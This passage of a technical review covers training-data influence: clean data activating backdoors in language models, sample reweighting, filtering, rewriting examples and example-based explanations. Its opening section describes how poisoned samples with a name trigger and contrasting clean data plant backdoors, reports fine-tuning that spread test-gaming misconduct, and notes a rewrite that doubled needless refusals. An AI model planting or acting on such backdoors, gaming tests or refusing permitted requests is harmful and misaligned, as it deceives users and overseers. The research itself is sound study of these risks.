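Adding data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned samples alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. The rate of German answers stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, the rate never rose above 4%. Removing the names from all the samples also reduced the rate to 0%, as did replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers.

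With the dataset fixed at 30,000 samples, the rate was 0% both when all the samples were clean and when all were poisoned. The highest average was 58.7%, with 30% of the samples poisoned. A second set of runs gave 36.7% with 30% poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Each group of samples has an effect only when the other is present, so removing either one lowers the rate from 72% to zero. If each group counts as one player, the Shapley value would assign 36 percentage points each to the poisoned and clean samples. The same poisoned sample can have no effect in one dataset and a decisive effect in another, and here the difference comes from clean samples that nobody would consider suspicious.

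The effect also occurs without hidden signals in number lists. In another experiment, each poisoned sample paired a request for a bird species with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. After training on 600 of these samples, in which the user was Michael, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's unrelated questions like a person from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 samples in which other users received current bird names raised this to 71.9%. These rates are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient.

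They also tested a small network on handwritten digits. The poisoned images were 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network labelled 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. All these runs had the same number of training steps.

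Even without the additional clean data, the network almost always classified new images of 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried the patch. It had therefore learned the backdoor for the digits that carried the patch in training, and the clean data made it extend the backdoor to other digits.

Misconduct can spread in the same way. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, with a system prompt that asked for it. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of the model's answers to other questions under that prompt were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The rate rose to 6.7% when all 970 samples were examples of gaming, and to 15.7% when 80% of the samples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. With this mix, the rate did not rise under the ordinary prompt.

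### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). In the poisoned samples the two always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the trait. Let u be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples with the same task, their model amounts to minimizing

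n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v²

The first term is small if the task and the trigger together account for the trait in the poisoned samples. The second penalizes attributing it to the task, because clean samples have the task but not the trait. The last two terms keep the model close to its original state. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task is a much larger part of the input than a name, so a smaller change to the model is enough to link the trait to it. At the minimum,

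v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so v determines how much of the trait the model shows. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | v |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.77 |
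| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

Without clean samples of the task, the model associates nearly all of the trait with the task, and adding more poisoned samples does not change that. Clean samples rule out the task as an explanation for the trait, so only the trigger remains. Unrelated clean data cannot do this, which is consistent with the German experiment, where general instructions failed.

Once clean samples are plentiful, adding more hardly changes v, which then depends on the number of poisoned samples. This may also be why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data mattered so little. Their pretraining datasets all contained billions of clean tokens, which gave the model plenty of clean text to contrast with the poisoned samples. The number of clean samples would matter most when they are scarce. Clean data had a related role in *SilentCall*, which reports that this data kept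 the backdoor from appearing without its trigger.

The regression does not explain every result. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned the German backdoor completely from 200,000 poisoned samples without any clean ones. In the experiment with 100,000 clean samples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 70% of the time after training on 1,500 poisoned samples, 18% after 500 and never after 400. The formula predicts a more gradual decline, from 0.25 with 500 poisoned samples to 0.21 with 400.

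This minimum depends on the training procedure as well as the data. The runs above used batches of 128 samples. With 500 poisoned samples and batches of 16, 32 or 64, none of nine runs learned the backdoor, although smaller batches meant more updates. With batches of 256, two of three runs reached 24%. Clarke and colleagues note that the backdoor began to appear at about the batch size where an average batch contains one poisoned sample. For the same reason, when there were only 500 poisoned samples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor again. All the language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models, so it is not yet known whether clean data can activate a poison during pretraining.

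## Training with unequal sample weights

Instead of altering the training data, as a poisoner does, a developer can change how much each sample counts. Training then minimizes

weighted loss = w₁ × loss on sample 1 + … + wₙ × loss on sample n

where the weights need not be 1/n. The iid assumption allows unequal weights, but it doesn't help a developer choose them.

A sample's influence doesn't change in proportion to its weight. On the five-point line, dividing the weight of the sample at x = 20 by 10 only moves the slope from 0.44 to 0.51, because the sample still determines 86% of its own fitted value. Dividing the weight by 100 raises the slope to 0.78, and the slope reaches 1 only when the weight is zero.

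### Correcting for a known shift

The best-understood weights correct for a difference between the training distribution p and the distribution q that the model will meet in use. Importance weighting gives a sample x the weight q(x)/p(x). As Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, recall, the p cancels when we take the expected value:

sum over x of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × loss(x) = sum over x of q(x) × loss(x)

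The weighted training loss therefore has the risk under q as its expected value, although every sample came from p.

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show pigeons and 10% show nightjars, but users will send equal numbers of both. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a pigeon and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a nightjar. Only the ratio of the weights affects which model is best, so we can use 1 and 9.

Unequal weights make the average noisier. If the losses are independent and have the same variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)². An ordinary average of m samples has variance σ²/m, so the weighted samples are worth

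effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

equally weighted ones. For 90 pigeons of weight 1 and 10 nightjars of weight 9, that is 180²/900 = 36. Balancing the classes by discarding 80 pigeons would be worse, since it would leave only 20 samples.

The effective sample size can shrink much more than this. In Koh and Liang's altered hospital data, only one of the 21 children who had not been readmitted remains. Importance weighting would give that child a weight of 21 and the three readmitted children a weight of 1 each, so the four children would have an effective sample size of about 24²/444 = 1.3. If all 21 had been missing, no weights could have corrected the data.

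### Should a hard sample count more or less?

Developers often don't know q, so many methods calculate weights from the training loss instead. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2018) points out that these methods follow two contradictory rules.

Some methods raise the weight of samples with a high loss. Boosting trains a series of classifiers, each with more emphasis on the samples that earlier ones got wrong. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 for a sample with p = 0.9 and 0.81 for one with p = 0.1.

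Worst-group training applies the same rule to groups of samples that the developer has defined in advance. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give the update:

new group weight ∝ old group weight × exp(ν × group's average loss)

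If two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2 and ν is 0.1, the first group's weight grows by 10.5% relative to the second's at each update. After 20 updates, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 7.4 times its initial value, provided the losses haven't changed.

Other methods lower the weight of samples with a high loss. Robust estimators do this to limit the effect of outliers. Self-paced learning starts with the easy samples by giving zero weight to any sample whose loss exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold as training proceeds.

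Each rule suits a different kind of hard sample. If the model gives the label "nightjar" a probability of 5% for a photograph of a nightjar, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3. The loss is the same if the photograph shows a pigeon mislabelled as a nightjar and the model again gives "nightjar" 5%. Raising the sample's weight helps if the label is correct but does harm if it is wrong. Feldman's learner has the same difficulty with samples that appear only once, and neither rule works well on a dataset with both rare classes and wrong labels. Ren and colleagues argue that the problem has no well-defined solution until someone specifies what unbiased data look like.

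### Learning weights from a few clean samples

Ren and colleagues specify this with a small set of clean, balanced examples. Their algorithm chooses new weights for every batch:

1. It gives each sample i in the batch a provisional weight εᵢ, starting at zero, and writes the next parameters as a function of these weights: θ(ε) = θ − α × (sum of εᵢgᵢ). Here gᵢ is the sample's gradient and α is the learning rate.
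2. It differentiates the loss on the clean examples at θ(ε) with respect to each εᵢ. By the chain rule, the result is −α × (gᵢ · g), where g is the gradient of the clean loss.
3. It reverses the signs, so that samples that lower the clean loss get positive weights, and replaces negative weights with zero.
4. It divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. If they are all zero, it leaves them at zero.
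5. It returns to θ and makes the real update with these weights.

For example, if four samples have products gᵢ · g of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.3, their weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

Before clipping, each weight is proportional to the credit TracIn would give the sample at that step, with the clean examples as the test data. It is also the influence function without the inverse Hessian. Ren and colleagues use influence to control training as it runs. A sample with a high loss gets more weight only if its gradient points in a direction that helps on the clean examples. The extra calculations roughly triple the training time.

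To test the method on imbalanced data, they trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s using 5,000 images, ten of which formed the clean set. Even with 200 times as many 9s as 4s, the error rate rose by only about 2 percentage points. It rose much more when they instead weighted examples in inverse proportion to class frequency, balanced the batches, or used methods that select the hardest examples.

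They also gave 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 wrong labels, either spread evenly over the other classes ("uniform") or all set to a single class ("background"). The clean set had 1,000 images for uniform errors and ten per class for background errors. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
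| Equal weights | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Equal weights, then training on the clean images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10 with uniform errors, random weights did almost as well as learned ones. Random weights contain no information about which labels are wrong, so most of the gain there must come from something other than identifying wrong labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights keep the network from fitting the errors. Random weights did much worse on the background errors, which are a better test of learned weights. But a simpler use of the same clean images, training on them after stopping the initial training early, reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points below learned weights.

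### When weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton found that sample weights can lose their effect in a network that trains for a long time. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from equal weights. Networks trained with different ratios agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks trained with the same ratio but different random seeds.

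Sample weights matter when a model has to trade errors on some samples against errors on others. A large network can fit all its training samples, so it doesn't face this tradeoff. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a theory of this effect, which can be illustrated with just two samples.

Put a cat at x = 0 and a dog at x = 4, and give the dog nine times the cat's weight. The model's score is a(x − t), so it predicts "dog" to the right of the boundary t, and a larger slope a makes it more confident. With an exponential loss, which resembles the usual classification loss for confident predictions, the total is

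e^(−at) + 9e^(−a(4 − t))

For a given a, the loss is lowest at t = 2 − 1.1/a, which puts the boundary at 0.90 if a = 1 and at 1.89 if a = 10. Since the model classifies both samples correctly, raising a always lowers the loss, so training moves the boundary toward 2, where it would be with equal weights.

This also explains why Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the effect with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so keeps *a* from growing indefinitely. The size of the effect then depends on the penalty's strength as well as the sample weights, and they note that nobody has a principled way to choose that strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the parameters and did not restore the effect.

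Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss's exponential tail and replace it with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin. The total in the example becomes 1/(at) + 9/(a(4 − t)), which is lowest at t = 1 for every a, so the weights keep their effect. In image experiments, this loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. With this loss, however, the best weight is no longer q/p. In their theoretical setting, they prove low error for weights near the cube of the class ratio, which would be 729 for our pigeons and nightjars.

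Zhai and colleagues show that sample weights can lose their effect even when they change during training. They consider a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than samples. Every update adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that reaches zero training loss ends at the same model. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. A penalty on the parameters helps only if it is large enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

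Sagawa and Hashimoto found that training large networks to minimize loss on the worst-performing group failed under ordinary settings, but that with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping it raised accuracy on that group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Many training runs are too short for the effect of the weights to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the results for the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

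### Weighting text for language models

Language models usually can't predict their pretraining text perfectly, so weights should still matter during pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven eighths of them general knowledge and one eighth mathematics. They then doubled the weight of the mathematics loss without changing the data. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 31.4% to 32.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

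The mathematics gain is large, but the improvement on MMLU may be noise, because each result comes from a single run and guessing would give 25%. The weights reduce the effective sample size only slightly, to 92% of the total for seven parts of weight 1 and one of weight 2, if we treat tokens as independent.

Developers change the data mixture more often than the loss. *XDoGE* (2025), for instance, uses language weights to set how often each language is sampled, so the model sees text in rare languages several times. Li and colleagues argue that sampling changes both how much of a domain the model sees and how strongly that domain affects each update, and that the best values of the two can differ.

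They also propose setting each domain's weight automatically, in proportion to 1/√(average loss of the domain), because domains with a high loss tend to have noisier gradients. This rule gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of general knowledge. In a longer run that included code, it improved all five test scores, by 0.8 to 17.1 points. The rule lowers the weight of high-loss domains, but *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and co-authors that raises the weight of high-loss samples and also reports better results. Both rules can work because a domain's average loss depends on the kind of text, while differences in loss within a domain may show which passages the model has not yet learned.

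Other methods weight individual tokens. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes one that emphasizes tokens for which the model's predictions are uncertain and another that uses a second model to select which tokens to train on.

### Weights of zero

Removing a sample is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but the results on vanishing weights don't apply to it, because Zhai and colleagues' convergence theorem requires every weight to stay above zero. In the cat and dog example, the boundary still moves toward 2 when the dog has a weight of 0.001, but a weight of zero removes the dog altogether. Consistent with this, Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class had a lasting effect on predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate for the missing images did not undo it.

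In *Less Is Better*, Wang and colleagues use influence functions to choose which training samples to remove. Earlier subsampling methods weighted each selected sample by the inverse of its selection probability. The weighted loss then equals the full training loss on average, so these methods were designed only to match the model trained on all the data. Wang and colleagues omit these weights and favor samples whose estimated influence lowers the loss on a held-out set.

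Removing every training sample that looks harmful can go wrong even on clean iid data. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the samples add up to zero, and so do their estimated influences on any test loss. For the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, for example, the gradients are 5, 4, 3, 2 and −14. Some samples will therefore look harmful unless every influence is zero. Removing them all fits the model to the random quirks of one held-out set, and Wang and colleagues report that this rule often failed badly on other data. Their method instead gradually lowers a sample's chance of selection as its estimated harm increases.

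Removing training samples seems to help most with goals that ordinary training is not designed to achieve. Chhabra and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training samples from four datasets, choosing them by their estimated influence on accuracy, fairness between groups or resistance to manipulated inputs. Fairness and resistance improved considerably. Accuracy, the usual goal of training, hardly changed except on one dataset, where it rose by 10%.

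Pruning can also target a spurious correlation, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. In *Severing spurious correlations with data pruning* (2025), Mulchandani and Kim remove a small subset of samples responsible for such a correlation before training. The timing matters. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested approximate methods for deleting samples from a network already trained on them, and the correlations remained.

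Dataset distillation creates a few synthetic images to train on instead of selecting from the original samples. It adjusts the pixels of these images until a network trained on them does well on the original data. The calculation resembles that of Ren and colleagues, but it takes derivatives with respect to pixels instead of sample weights. The resulting images are not drawn from the original distribution and need not look like real photographs.

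### Does filtering help language models?

Most developers filter web text before pretraining. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But after many passes through the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

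Even text with its words in random order could help. After training on about 11 billion tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of the tested amounts of shuffled text than with none. A shuffled document still shows which terms occur together.

These experiments had unusually little data, and the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens to repeat. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter may become best at around 10³⁰ computing operations, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments. Filtering still helps when data is plentiful and the training budget is fixed. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did better on eight tasks than models trained on the same number chosen at random. Giving a sample zero weight is useful if the model trains on a better sample instead,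 but wastes data if the model only repeats samples it has already learned from.

Filtering out a particular behaviour is harder. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 25,000 examples. They scored the examples by how much they contributed to habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid, then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusing harmful requests the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the phrase about feelings or something similar, yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use it less.

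The scoring methods had some use. In a test mixture of 6,000 samples of bad financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, removing the 6,000 that another language model scored highest reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, compared with 13.9% after removing 6,000 at random. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the other habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any examples of an assistant's answers bring them out. Training only on coding problems also produced many of them.

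### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results mean that influential samples are the wrong ones to change, or that changing their weights is the wrong intervention. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to choose the 1,600 examples predicted to most encourage this and the 1,600 predicted to most discourage it. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and replaced its answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer". After each change, they retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

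Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Using other weights or larger groups did not make the effects more consistent. Rewriting the examples worked in all four models, and the effect grew with the number rewritten. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer.

| Model | Original answers | 1,600 random answers rewritten | Encouraging group rewritten | Discouraging group rewritten |
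|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. They are less reliable for predicting the effect of deletion, partly because influence estimates are generally inaccurate in neural networks, and partly because deletion leaves 62,400 other examples, many of which may produce the same behaviour.

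A weight can only change the length of a sample's gradient or remove it, while a new answer changes the gradient's direction. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence of the discouraging examples with their new answers, the scores changed sign. Rewriting therefore does not measure the influence of the original samples, since it adds 1,600 new answers to the data.

The models did not become much better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the discouraging group raised by 16 points the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer. Overall accuracy stayed at 70% because the model also declined more questions that it should have answered.

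The side effect was worse when Luo and colleagues used the same method to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests. Rewriting the encouraging group raised the model's score on HarmBench, a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, from 84.1% to 85.9%. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether it avoids needlessly refusing harmless requests, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

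## Explaining predictions with training examples and prototypes

Developers also explain predictions by showing users a few training examples next to the model's answer. The software may have picked an example because it resembles the input, represents a larger group, or influenced the prediction. Users may take the examples as the reason for the answer, whichever way the software picked them.

On the five-point line, these reasons lead to different samples. For a prediction at x = 3, the most similar sample is the one at x = 3 itself. It is also the median of the inputs, so it represents them reasonably well. But removing it lowers the prediction only from 2.68 to 2.58, while removing the least similar sample, at x = 20, raises it to 3.

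### Dogs that help a network recognize a fish

Koh and Liang used their photographs of dogs and fish to compare similarity with influence. They trained the top layer of the image network, keeping the other layers frozen, and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. This kernel measures the similarity of two images by exp(−γ × squared distance between their pixels), where γ is a constant, so similarity falls toward zero as that distance grows. They then picked a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and estimated how much each training image had influenced the two predictions.

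For the support vector machine, training images far from the test image in pixel distance had almost no influence, while nearby images of fish mostly helped and nearby images of dogs mostly hurt. For the network, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Images of both fish and dogs could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful were of dogs.

The influence formula explains how a dog can help. The network's top layer is a logistic regression, for which a training image helps if

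(test label) × (training label) × f(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ f(training)

is positive. The labels are +1 for fish and −1 for dogs, f is the list of features that the frozen layers compute, and H is the Hessian. For a fish and a dog, the labels multiply to −1, so the dog helps if the last factor is negative. This means that, after the correction for curvature, the two images have opposite features. Training on the dog teaches the model to answer "dog" for features like the dog's, and therefore "fish" for opposite ones. Koh and Liang report that the helpful dogs looked very different from the fish to the model.

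This comparison used one test image, and the estimates leave out the data that trained the frozen layers. It still shows that an influential example can be a poor illustration. A user shown a dog to explain the prediction "fish" would probably think the software had failed.

### A prediction as a sum over training samples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a prediction exactly into contributions from the training samples. A network's last layer multiplies the features f(x) by a weight matrix W to get one score per class, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose that training minimizes

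(1/n) × (L₁ + … + Lₙ) + λ‖W‖²

where Lᵢ is the loss on sample i and λ is the strength of an L2 penalty on the last layer. At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

(1/n) × (sum of gᵢfᵢᵀ) + 2λW = 0

Here fᵢ is the feature vector of sample i, and gᵢ is the derivative of its loss with respect to its scores. Solving for W and multiplying by f(x) gives

scores for x = sum over i of αᵢ × (fᵢ · f(x)), where αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

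Each term, which Yeh and colleagues call a representer value, is the similarity between a training sample and the input, multiplied by a weight for each class. The result holds at any stationary point, even if the network's loss has many minima.

With the usual classification loss, suppose the model gives a training photograph of a fish a 90% probability of "fish" and 10% of "dog". The photograph's weight is then 0.1/(2λn) for "fish" and −0.1/(2λn) for "dog". For inputs with similar features, the photograph raises the "fish" score and lowers the "dog" score. Yeh and colleagues call these effects excitatory and inhibitory. Weights are larger in magnitude for photographs that the model fits poorly.

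A representer value doesn't measure the effect of removing a sample. If a training set consists of two identical samples, each contributes half of every score. Removing one leaves the average loss unchanged, so the scores stay the same and the remaining sample contributes all of them. In many image networks, representer values also can't identify the dog images that help the model recognize a fish. The last features in these networks are never negative, so the similarity between a dog and a fish is at least zero. The dog's weight for "fish" is negative, so its contribution can't raise that score.

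The method also treats the features as fixed, although training samples shaped the earlier layers that compute them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this as a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can cover the whole model. Ignoring the earlier layers can miss much of a sample's influence. Feldman and Zhang found almost none of the memorization in CIFAR-100 when they trained only the last layer.

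For networks trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer, with a penalty, to reproduce the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the refitted probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. Fitting took about 7 seconds. Computing the representer values of all training images for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Influence functions also gave estimates of exactly zero for over 30% of the test images. They measure changes in loss, which is almost flat when a model is very confident, while representer values divide the score itself among the training images.

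Yeh and colleagues used the method to study a network that classified animals. It misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the "antelope" score most. These four images showed antelopes, but their labels named another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels trained the network to lower the "antelope" score when small antelopes appear with large objects. This is a plausible lead, but confirming it would require retraining with corrected labels.

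### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is a training example that represents many others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone give too simple a picture of a dataset, so they add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes fail to cover.

Their method, MMD-critic, picks prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the whole dataset. It measures the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For samples x₁, …, xₙ, prototypes z₁, …, zₘ and a similarity function k,

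MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity within the data, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second makes the discrepancy smaller when the prototypes resemble many samples, and the third makes it larger when they resemble each other. MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time, always the one that gives the smallest discrepancy. Under certain conditions on k, this achieves at least 63% of the largest possible value of the first term minus MMD².

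To find criticisms, the method computes for each remaining sample

w(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A large positive w(x) means the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and a large negative w(x) means they over-represent it. The method picks samples where w is far from zero, with an extra term that favours a varied selection.

The table shows this applied to the inputs of the five-point line, with one prototype, one criticism and a similarity that halves with each unit of distance.

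| x | Average similarity to the data | w(x) | Change in slope on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.023 |
| 2 | 0.450 | −0.050 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.450 | (prototype) | +0.005 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.125 | +0.009 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | +0.560 |

The inputs 2 and 3 are almost tied, but 3 becomes the prototype because it is slightly closer to 20, which is the criticism. Removing the prototype hardly changes the line, while removing the criticism more than doubles the slope. However, criticisms are not always influential, because this calculation, like Shapley Homology, ignores the labels.

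### Why a good prototype is easy to replace

A good prototype tends to have little influence because the model would learn the same thing from the many samples similar to it. In the influence function, a typical sample usually has a small gradient because the model predicts it well. The similar samples also increase the curvature of the training loss along that gradient, so upweighting or removing the prototype changes the parameters less.

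Suppose a model represents each subpopulation by the mean of its samples. Removing one of m samples moves the mean by 1/(m − 1) of that sample's distance from the original mean. The most common subpopulation in Feldman's Zipf example has 4,390 samples, so the fraction is 1/4,389. A prototype is also close to the mean, so removing it changes the model very little. But a person who wants to know what the subpopulation looks like would learn more from the prototype than from an unusual member.

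The same prototype can become influential if the other samples are removed. Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes by classifying each handwritten digit by its nearest prototype alone, and the results were competitive with those of other selection methods. In such a classifier, one prototype may be the only example of a way of writing a 7, so removing it could change the prediction for every 7 written that way.

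In their criticism of the iid assumption, Zhang and colleagues cite two works on explaining models through representative samples or prototypes, the paper on representer points and *MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017). *MARGIN* connects each sample to its nearest neighbours in a graph and assigns it a number, such as the share of its neighbours with a different label. It then subtracts a weighted combination of the neighbours' numbers from each sample's number and squares the result. It calls this score "influence", although the score measures how much a sample stands out from its neighbours rather than how a model would change without it. To find prototypes, *MARGIN* bases the number on MMD and looks among the samples with low scores.

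Scores like these can be useful without measuring influence on a model. Anirudh and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, then checked the 30% of samples with the highest scores. They found nearly 95% of the flipped labels, about 10 percentage points more than with influence functions. Neither the scores nor the prototypes are evidence against the iid assumption, because independent draws usually include both typical and isolated samples.

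### Networks that compare parts of images

Prototypes can also be part of the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with learned prototypes. For 200 bird species, it has ten prototypes per species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a feature vector for each cell.
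2. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to every cell and converts it to a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. It adds up these similarities, with weights for each species, to get the species' scores.

One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 to a prototype of its wing.

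The prototypes start training as free vectors. Extra loss terms pull every training photograph toward some prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. The developers then replace each prototype with the closest cell from any training photograph of its species, so they can show it as a real piece of an image. Finally, they adjust the weights of the last layer.

ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same networks without prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, similar to that of some of the best models of the time.

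These explanations are faithful in one important respect, because the network computes its scores from the similarities it shows. An explanation constructed after training may have no such connection to the prediction. But a high similarity doesn't mean that the photograph supplying the prototype had much influence. Without that photograph, the developers would use the next closest cell, perhaps a nearly identical woodpecker head. All the other training photographs also helped shape the features the network uses to measure distance.

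The similarities the network finds can also differ from those a person sees. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that noise and JPEG compression can corrupt these similarities. The highlighted patch can be misleading too, because each grid cell depends on pixels from a much larger area than its own. A picture of a bird's head doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, its shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining the prototypes.

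### Do examples help people?

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new photograph to one of six groups of animals, such as red foxes or kit foxes. The participants saw prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, randomly chosen examples or a much larger set of images for each group.

| Images shown | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
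| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| Larger set | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

Guessing would give 17%. Carefully chosen examples seem to have helped more than random ones, and more than a large collection that took longer to look through. But there were only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) also points out in the slides *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* With so few people and such large standard deviations, the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance.

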